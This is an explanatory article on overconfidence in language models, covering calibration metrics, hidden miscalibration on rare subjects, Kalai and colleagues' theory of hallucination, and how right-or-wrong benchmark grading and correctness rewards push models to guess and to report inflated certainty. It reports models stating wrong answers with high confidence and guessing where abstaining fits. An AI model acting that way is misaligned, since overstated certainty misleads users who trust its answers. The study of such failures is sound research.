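# Overconfidence in language models on unfamiliar questions, rare facts and multi-step reasoning

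## What overconfidence means and how it is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each token in its vocabulary and then picking one. Some of its answers to questions about medicine, law, history and mathematics are wrong, which readers can tolerate if the doubtful ones come with a warning. A model is overconfident when it expresses or implies more certainty than its accuracy justifies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average in the answers they favoured, but 79% of those answers were right.

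A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy over a set of answers. A single wrong answer is not enough to show this, since a model that answers with 60% confidence should be wrong four times in ten. A wrong answer given at or above some stated confidence level, such as 95%, is called a confident error. Confident errors are particularly harmful because users who check only low-confidence answers will miss them. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in twenty of its 95% answers wrong, so confident errors are evidence of overconfidence only when they occur more often than the confidence level allows.

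Developers build these models in stages, and the stages matter for much of the evidence. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good replies. In preference training, they use judgements of which of two answers is better, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they reward answers that an automatic check finds correct, for instance by comparing them with the known solution of a mathematics problem. Developers use RLVR widely for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Base models and assistants are hard to compare because a base model often cannot follow a request to explain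 or rate its answer. For this reason, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, left base models out of their tests on long answers and compared them with assistants only on the probabilities of multiple-choice letters.

### Three ways of reading a model's confidence

Token probability, the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, is the most direct measure of its confidence and requires no further prompt. When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities have to be combined. Their product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36 even if the answer is correct. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) therefore uses the geometric mean, which gives 0.95 in the same case. A variant called P(True) prompts the model to label a given answer true or false, and uses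 the probability of the label "true". These methods all require access to token probabilities, which commercial providers often restrict. Michael and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens at each position for GPT-4o, and none for OpenAI's o3.

Measuring stated confidence needs no such access, because the researcher simply asks the model how sure it is and the model writes a number or a phrase. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability between 0 and 1. For multiple-choice questions, they asked for one probability per option and rescaled the probabilities if they did not add up to 1. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase is tied to a range of probabilities (0.9 to 1.0 for "Almost certain"), so the phrases can be scored like numbers.

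A model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates any other text. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found signs of this in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models could report any whole number from 0 to 100, but each used only 15 to 28 of these 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95 and was right on 85% of those answers.

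To measure sampling agreement, a researcher asks the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculates the share of samples that give the same answer. If seven samples in ten name the same year, the agreement is 0.7. The method takes a lot of computation and needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers count as the same. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness. For example, a model that repeats a popular misconception in all ten samples has an agreement of 1.0.

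These measures can disagree about the same answer because they measure different things. Token probability applies to a particular wording. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which mean the same thing but divide the probability among them. Sampling agreement counts all three as the same answer. Written reasoning can make token probability too high, because once it contains a sentence such as "therefore the answer should be C", the token C becomes almost certain, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael and colleagues encountered this problem in a planned comparison of token probability with stated confidence across their question sets, and reported the comparison with a warning. Sampling agreement largely avoids the problem because the model reasons afresh for each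 sample, and weak reasoning will often lead to a different answer.

Results from Müller and colleagues fit that account. They generated 685,000 responses to scientific and mathematical questions, using up to 20 models, and computed several confidence measures on the same outputs so that chance differences in sampling would not affect the comparison. Sampling agreement rose and fell with accuracy. Stated confidence and P(True) clustered near the top of the scale and were only weakly related to whether the answer was right, though the gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on stated confidence. The questions all had checkable answers, which makes agreement easy to count, and the method would be harder to apply to open-ended questions.

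A model's tone can also be overconfident. The model may write "The composer died in 1743" without hedging, yet give a different year each time it answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score that compares the decisiveness of each claim, meaning how sure it sounds to a reader, with how consistent the model's answers are under repeated sampling. A score of 1 means that tone matches consistency exactly, and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

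Hedging words alone do not reliably show how confident a model is. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) finds that models use the same markers for substantially different levels of internal confidence on different datasets, often in line with task difficulty. "Probably" can therefore reflect a different level of confidence on an easy quiz than on a hard one. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), which covers short answers in English, also concludes that models struggle to use such words consistently. Even a high rating for assertive tone in the 2026 study does not necessarily mean that the model is confident in an answer, because the scoring prompt gives full marks to replies that dodge the question.

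### Calibration and the scores built on it

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. The simplest summary of a mismatch is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over a set of questions. The gap is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

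Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at each level separately. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 72 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 58 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.18 in the first bin and 0.02 in the second. The bins are the same size, so the ECE is the average of these differences, 0.10. Mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 0.65, so the overconfidence gap is also 0.10. The two figures are equal because the model is overconfident in both bins.

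The Brier score does not use bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. In the example, the squared difference at 0.9 confidence is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, while at 0.6 it is 0.16 and 0.36. The average over all 200 answers is 0.239. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is best when the reported probability equals the true belief. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c = p. This property lets developers use such scores as training rewards.

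To be useful, confidence needs discrimination as well as calibration. Lin and colleagues point out that a constant guess equal to the overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from it which answers to trust. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The table shows scores for the same 200 answers under three sets of confidence values.

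| Confidence values | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.239 | 0.58 |
| Constant guess: 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 0.72 and 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.58 |

ECE does not distinguish the useless constant from the corrected values, and the Brier score separates them only slightly. The constant also gets a better (lower) Brier score than the model's original confidence values, even though those contained some information. A standard decomposition shows why. A constant guess at the right overall rate scores 0.228. The original values score 0.239, because miscalibration adds 0.016 and separating the better answers from the worse subtracts only 0.005. A single Brier score is therefore hard to interpret, and careful studies report it alongside a measure of ranking.

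Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The simplest method is to withhold any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the model in the example would answer half of the questions, and its error rate on those would be 28%, against 35% on the full set. The right threshold depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and an abstention scores zero, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 0.75. The example model would answer when its confidence is 0.9, but only 72% of those answers are right, so it would lose an average of 0.12 points per question.

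Abstentions are hard to include in the other scores because a refusal has neither a confidence nor an outcome. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because their plan had no rule for scoring them. They also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which cut their set of law-school logic questions from 230 to 86. Both choices are reasonable and openly reported, but the first removes some of the replies that expressed doubt.

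### How a good average can hide a bad subgroup

Overall calibration figures can hide overconfidence on rare subjects. Suppose a model gives every answer with 0.9 confidence. 90% of its questions concern common subjects, on which it is right 95% of the time, and the other 10% concern rare subjects, on which it is right 45% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets 855 common ones and 45 rare ones right, so its overall accuracy is 0.9. This equals its confidence, so the overconfidence gap and the ECE are both zero. But the gap on the rare questions is 0.45, so the model is badly overconfident for a user who asks only about rare subjects.

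Grouping loss is the part of the Brier score that comes from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. The model above has a Brier score of 0.09. If it had reported 0.95 on the common questions and 0.45 on the rare ones, its score would have been 0.0675. The difference of 0.0225 is grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) introduced a method for estimating a lower bound on grouping loss and found it in pre-trained vision and language models, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

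A model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident or underconfident on particular groups of questions. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, an open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. Over the whole set, confidence closely matched accuracy. Calibration was worse for less popular people, and it also varied by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and the French but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Mistral-7B is old and small by current standards, so newer models may not be poorly calibrated on the same groups.

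The remedy in principle is multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within each group on a list, even where the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if medicine is on the list, the scores must match accuracy on average across medical questions, not only across all questions. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) warns that without such a requirement, scores can be perfectly calibrated overall but very badly miscalibrated for some subgroups. However, someone has to draw up the list first, and they may not know which groups are miscalibrated.

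Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, try to find the groups from the data. They subtract each answer's confidence from its outcome, then train a second model to place questions with similar errors close together. Averaging over neighbouring questions then reveals regions of over- or underconfidence. In a synthetic test with one overconfident, one underconfident and one accurate cluster, the overall calibration curve looked nearly perfect, while the method's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. They also applied the method to twelve language models on four benchmarks and found hidden regions in many cases. In others, the model's errors were much the same across all questions, so an overall average is often, but not always, misleading.

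### The three conditions under which the gap tends to widen

An out-of-distribution question differs in kind, subject or date from the data used to fit the model or its calibration. The definition includes calibration data because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model has seen in training, so they can seldom prove that a question is new to it. They can know which questions its calibration was tuned on. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of models that grade other models' answers, treat calibration as a property of a model on a particular distribution of cases. They also note that a model can rank well and still be poorly calibrated. Any correction that changes confidence values but keeps their order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a good ranking on new material does not show whether the probabilities are accurate.

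A long-tail fact is one that appears rarely in the training text. Researchers usually cannot count how often a fact appears, so they use proxies. Chen and colleagues used the number of other Wikipedia pages that link to a person's page. This proxy is rough because a scientist with few links may be discussed in many specialist articles, and the count is a poor measure of coverage in other languages.

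Multi-step reasoning covers questions whose answer depends on a chain of inferences. Confidence can refer to one step or to the whole chain, and good calibration on the steps does not guarantee good calibration on the chain. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin flip. If two steps both succeed when the coin lands heads, confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated and the product is 0.25, but the chain succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the step confidences and their product stay the same, but the chain never succeeds. The size and direction of the product's error depend on how the errors in different steps are related, and the step confidences contain no information about that.

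The conditions overlap. A question about last month's news is out-of-distribution by date and concerns a fact that the training text does not contain. Finding the birth year of an obscure engineer's doctoral supervisor takes two steps and two long-tail facts. A newly written competition problem may need long reasoning in an unfamiliar form but no rare facts. Accuracy tends to fall in all of these cases, and models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A wide gap between confidence and accuracy on rare facts might therefore reflect only their difficulty. To show that rarity itself widens the gap, a study has to compare rare and common facts that are about equally hard for the model, and few studies do this.

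### Where the measurements go wrong

ECE depends on how answers are binned. If 78 of the 100 answers at 0.6 in the earlier example were right and the rest stayed the same, the ECE would be 0.18 with separate bins for 0.6 and 0.9. With one bin from 0.5 to 1, the errors would cancel and the ECE would be zero. Lin and colleagues cite research in which the number of bins, or the choice between bins of equal width and bins of equal count, changed the ranking of methods. Kim and Kang found a much smaller effect when they compared token probability with stated confidence. Using a different estimator of ECE changed the difference between the two measures by only 0.005 to 0.027. Bin choice probably matters most when samples are small, methods have similar scores, or confidence values are bunched together. Bunching is common with stated confidence, and Dai and Wang observe that it leaves most bins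 sparse or empty. Michael and colleagues put answers with a confidence of exactly 1 in a separate bin, so that claims of certainty, at least, are measured separately.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, however large it is. Michael and colleagues found an ECE of 0.24 both for GPT-4o when judging whether supplied answers were true and for DeepSeek-V3 on reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4o was overconfident, with 76% confidence and 52% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 was underconfident, with 73% confidence and 95% accuracy. The study therefore reports the overconfidence gap separately.

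Some models come close to producing a constant guess. Müller and colleagues describe instruction-tuned models that put nearly all their probability on a single option for almost every question. If that near-constant value happens to match the model's accuracy, the ECE is low even though the confidence values are useless for deciding which answers to check. They call this collapse polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence, because a polarized model has lost the information that a later correction would need. They therefore print a calibration plot beside every ECE.

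Grading errors also affect measured overconfidence. On large test sets, a program usually decides which answers are right, and it can be wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer with 0.9 confidence, and the grader rejects one correct answer in twenty because of an unexpected spelling. Measured accuracy drops to 0.855, and the model appears overconfident by 0.045. A lenient grader has the opposite effect. Kim and Kang by default accept an answer if it contains the reference answer or the reference contains it, and they found that changing this rule could in some settings reverse which confidence measure did better. For summaries and one set of trick questions, Afrin and Shihab count overlapping words and send borderline cases to a small language model. They call these labels imperfect proxies and do not base their main calibration claims on them. Müller and colleagues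 avoided open-ended questions to keep grading errors separate from errors in confidence, so their figures are cleaner but cover a narrower range of questions.

The wording of the request is perhaps the most troublesome source of variation, and it affects token probability as well as stated confidence. Kim and Kang took five open models and four question sets, held every answer fixed, and varied only the text before it. The mean token probability of the answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them, which also asked for a confidence. The models appeared underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 with the full prompt. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence, so the ranking of answers also changed. In 8 of the 20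 combinations, the change of prompt reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. The shift came mostly from the instruction and little from the exact position of the answer. The models mainly had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones, up to 72 billion.

The effects look milder for stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score of 0.986 when the request for an answer was reworded and 0.913 when the request for confidence was reworded. Smaller models were less steady. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet were given two similar requests for confidence on 100 questions, and the scores from the two requests correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This is only partly reassuring, because a high correlation means that the answers keep roughly the same order, but every score could still have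 risen by ten points, which would raise the overconfidence gap by the same amount.

The choice of scale also affects how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 did this better than one from 0 to 100 in every model they tried, though the gain for GPT-5.2 was small. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings still clustered near the top.

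Measured confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own turn of the conversation than when the user supplies it. Kim and Kang found something similar without naming an author. Stated confidence barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for the model's own mistakes. Two studies that put the same questions to the same model can therefore report different gaps between confidence and accuracy, and a difference of a few points between models means little unless the prompts, scale and grading rule were the same.

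## Theoretical reasons to expect overconfidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two arguments for why language models present falsehoods as facts. The pretraining argument is that a base model that fits its training text well must produce some false statements, even if the text contains none. This argument predicts errors but not overconfidence. The grading argument is that developers then judge models by tests on which a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know". It explains why models answer when they should abstain and, with some further steps, why their token probabilities rise.

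### Why a well-trained base model makes errors

A model can avoid ever making a false statement by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting random passages from an error-free training text. Neither kind of model is good at predicting new text, which is the purpose of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues therefore study models that do predict text well.

Their proof compares writing statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

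err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration.

Both kinds of misjudgement contribute to the factor of two. A falsehood that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the rate of false output as to the rate of misjudgement. Now suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 20% of real text. If δ is small, about 20% of the model's own output must also consist of statements to which it gives a low probability. Valid statements are too few to fill that share at such low probabilities, so nearly all of it is false.

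δ is the difference between the training text and the model's output in the share of statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Anyone who can sample from both can estimate δ by counting these statements. Kalai and colleagues also show that δ equals the steepness of the training loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. This slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so ordinary pretraining should leave δ small.

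The result becomes concrete for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data predicts. A model cannot work out the birthday of someone its training text never mentions, so its error rate depends on how often such people come up. A classical result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the answer: the chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr (other papers call it the monofact rate). They prove that for arbitrary facts, with at least 99% probability,

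err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of them wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar bound in 2024, without questions or abstentions.

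The guaranteed minimum is well below the singleton rate when the sample is small. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the minimum is only 8% for a million training examples, rising to 18% for a hundred million.

The singleton rate in the bound is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text mentions 200 people once each and 80 people ten times each, 71% of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The bound also allows for a model that gets every once-mentioned fact right. To show that the bound is nearly tight, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that remembers every fact it has seen, including the singletons, and errs only on facts that are missing from the text. Singletons matter to the bound because they indicate how much is missing. Benchmarks on long-tail facts can test separately whether real models also forget facts they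 have seen once.

### Why these errors are not overconfidence

Three hypothetical models know the birthdays of everyone in their training text, which always gives a date. One in five birthday questions is about someone the text does not mention. The models differ only in how they handle these questions.

| Reply about an unseen person | Errors over all questions | δ | Probability given to the reply | Chance that the reply is a correct date |
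|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random date, with probability spread evenly over 365 dates | 20% | 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0.2 | 1 | none given |
| One invented date, always the same | 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.003 |

A model that picks dates at random makes as many errors as one that always repeats the same invented date, but only the second is overconfident. The first gives its answer a token probability of 1 in 365, which matches its accuracy, and it is the model the theorem describes. Pretraining gives no reason to expect a base model to settle on a single date.

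The model that abstains has a δ of 0.2 even though everything it asserts is true, because δ compares the model's output with the training text, and "I don't know" makes up a fifth of the output and none of the text. In the sense used for benchmarks, where confidence has to match accuracy, this model is perfectly calibrated. The 2024 result is best known as the claim that calibrated models must hallucinate, which holds only when calibration means matching the training text. Even in that sense, δ is a weak test. A model that gave every possible string the same probability would have a δ of zero, and Kalai and colleagues point out that δ checks a single threshold while ECE covers the whole range.

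These errors are therefore avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. However, such a system no longer matches the training text, so pretraining alone will not produce it.

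Even a model with calibrated probabilities can sound overconfident if it states a randomly chosen date without hedging. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Three attempts are weak evidence, but we would expect varied answers without hedging from a model that spreads its probability over many dates and rarely abstains.

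### What pretraining leaves unprotected

Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next, averaged over the training text. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model with unlimited data and capacity would do best by matching the true probabilities on every question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal result that minimising this loss leads to calibration. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 before post-training are consistent with this result, at least on multiple-choice questions. But real models have limited data and capacity, and pretraining minimises their average loss rather than their loss on each question.

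Rare subjects carry little weight in the average training loss. Take the earlier example of a model that gives 0.9 confidence to answers on rare subjects and is right 45% of the time. If we treat each answer as either right or wrong, lowering the confidence to 0.45 would cut the log loss on those questions by 0.63. If those questions make up one in a thousand training examples, the average loss falls by only 0.0006. A model with limited capacity can easily reduce the average loss more by improving slightly on common text.

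If a model cannot tell rare subjects from common ones, the best it can do is give both the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on the two combined. This makes it overconfident on whichever group is harder, which is usually the rare facts. This argument is weaker for a model that has learned to recognise an obscure name as obscure.

Training does even less to calibrate a model on out-of-distribution questions, because the loss contains no term for them. A model can reach the lowest possible loss on its training text and still be badly overconfident or underconfident on questions unlike any in that text. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a cause of error but prove nothing specific about it. Their example is whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, a question that may be unlikely in the training text. Their theorem for questions and answers assumes that users'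 questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect that error rates may be higher where it fails.

Errors in the training text can also cause overconfidence. A model that matches its training text will repeat a popular misconception about as often as people write it. Its probabilities are then calibrated to what people write, but overconfident as estimates of whether a statement is true. The theorem does not cover this problem because it assumes error-free text.

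### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average and an abstention scores nothing. Guessing a stranger's birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average. Some guess will score better on average than abstaining whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

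When models are scored by accuracy, one that abstains when it should scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues give an example in their 2026 paper. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made many fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

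To find out how common this kind of grading is, they reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for an abstention. These include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. But its marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a partly invented answer. They inferred this from the guide and did not test how WildBench marks abstentions in practice.

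The ten benchmarks were chosen for their influence, so we cannot infer from them what share of all tests reward guessing. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, also contains a test of social bias in which "unknown" is often the correct answer. But influential tests are the right ones to examine for this argument, because developers focus most on the tests that everyone reports. For the same reason, Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination benchmarks will help much while the main ones continue to reward guessing. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn credit when the search finds nothing.

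Right-or-wrong grading can explain why models guess when they don't know the answer, but it does little to explain why they sound sure. A grader that checks only the final answer gives the same mark to "1743" and to "possibly 1743, but I am guessing". The best policy under such grading is to answer every question, and a model could do that while reporting its confidence accurately each time. High stated confidence therefore needs a further explanation, such as graders that mark down hedged answers or training data in which good answers sound certain.

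### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the grading and to state the rule in the question itself. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right scores best by following the instruction. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, which is the penalty for a target of two thirds. The 2026 version corrects the figure and also describes an equivalent rule with no penalties, in which a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention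 earns t points. With a target of 0.75, abstaining earns 0.75 points, so guessing scores better on average only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues say a model has behavioural calibration if it answers and abstains in line with every stated target. Testers can check this by comparing right answers, errors and abstentions at different targets, without asking the model for a number. Numerical confidence is closely related to these targets, however. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a model that states a confidence c and is scored against every target below c. They prove that adding up these scores, with any positive weights that keep the sum finite, gives a proper scoring rule. If the weight on each target t is 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 −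 c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The reward is therefore 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. Developers have since tried rewards of this kind in training.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested confidence targets on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The check reduced errors in all four models, but under ordinary accuracy grading it lowered every score, by 0.03 for Claude Opus 4.5 up to 0.13 for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated confidence target of 0.5, the check raised every score, by 0.03 for Claude Opus 4.5 up to 0.12 for GPT-5.

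The same experiment gives direct evidence of overconfidence. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A score below zero at a target of 0.75 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models did abstain more often as the target rose, but not often enough. SimpleQA consists of hard factual questions, so the result may not carry over to easier ones. The experiment also doesn't show where the overconfidence came from, because all four models had already finished training.

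### What a reward for correctness does to confidence

Benchmarks influence training indirectly, through developers' choices, whereas RLVR trains the model directly on a score, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a type of question has two possible answers. The first is right in 60% of cases and the second in 40%, and nothing in the question tells the model which case it is facing. A base model trained on such cases would give the first answer a probability of 0.6, which is calibrated. Now let reinforcement learning change this probability to q. The expected reward is

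0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The average reward rises steadily with q, from 0.52 at q = 0.6 to its maximum of 0.6 at q = 1. The reward therefore favours always giving the first answer. That answer's token probability goes to 1 while it is still right only 60% of the time, which leaves an overconfidence gap of 0.4. Sampling agreement also rises to 1, because every sample gives the same answer.

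Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities. If the weight on this penalty is β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(expected reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds on the first answer are

(0.6/0.4) × exp((0.6 − 0.4)/0.1) = 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1

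so its probability is 11.1/12.1, or about 0.92. The penalty slows the drift towards certainty without preventing it. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance that the better answer is right | Its probability after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | above 0.999 | 1 |

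With a penalty, better-supported answers still get higher probabilities, so a later correction could in principle recover the original values. Without one, every answer ends up with a probability of 1, and the differences between answers are lost. This resembles the polarization that Müller and colleagues observed.

The same formula applies to abstention. Suppose the starting model says "I don't know" half the time and otherwise gives an answer with a 30% chance of being right. With β = 0.1, rewarding only correctness reduces abstentions to about 5%. Adding a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5, instead raises abstentions to about 98%. Small changes to the reward can therefore greatly change how often a model abstains.

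These figures are for the best possible policy under each reward, and real training may stop well short of it. They also hold only if the model cannot tell the cases apart. If it can learn which questions have which answer, by reasoning or by memorising the training set, accuracy rises along with probability and the gap may shrink. The effect should therefore be largest on questions the model cannot resolve even after training.

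If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the expected reward is p, the probability of a correct answer. The model earns the same whether it writes "90% sure" or "20% sure" next to its answer. Tan and colleagues confirm formally that such a reward favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence in the number the model states. They place it at the overconfident end of a range of rewards only because it is the limit of a series of rewards that punish overconfidence less and less.

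Reinforcement learning on correctness can change a model's stated confidence as a side effect, because the same network produces both the answer and the stated confidence, but theory does not predict whether it will rise or fall. Preference training can reward confident wording directly, because the people or models judging the answers see the wording and may prefer an assured tone. If stated confidence rises after post-training, experiments are needed to determine which stage caused it.

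### How well the theory has held up

The pretraining argument rests on the strong assumptions that each question has a single right answer, chosen at random, which can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect that relaxing most of these would raise the error rate, so the bound would still hold. Relaxing the assumption that facts are random would lower the error rate. A person's name and profession are clues to when and where they were born, so a model can often do better than chance on a fact it has never seen.

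The singleton account does not explain why models have often invented references. Authors and publishers mention books and articles in many places, so references should have a low singleton rate. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause is a poor model, meaning a network that does not store titles as reliably as a database would. They give letter counting as another example. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. The general theorem covers such errors, but it provides no simple statistic like the singleton rate for predicting them.

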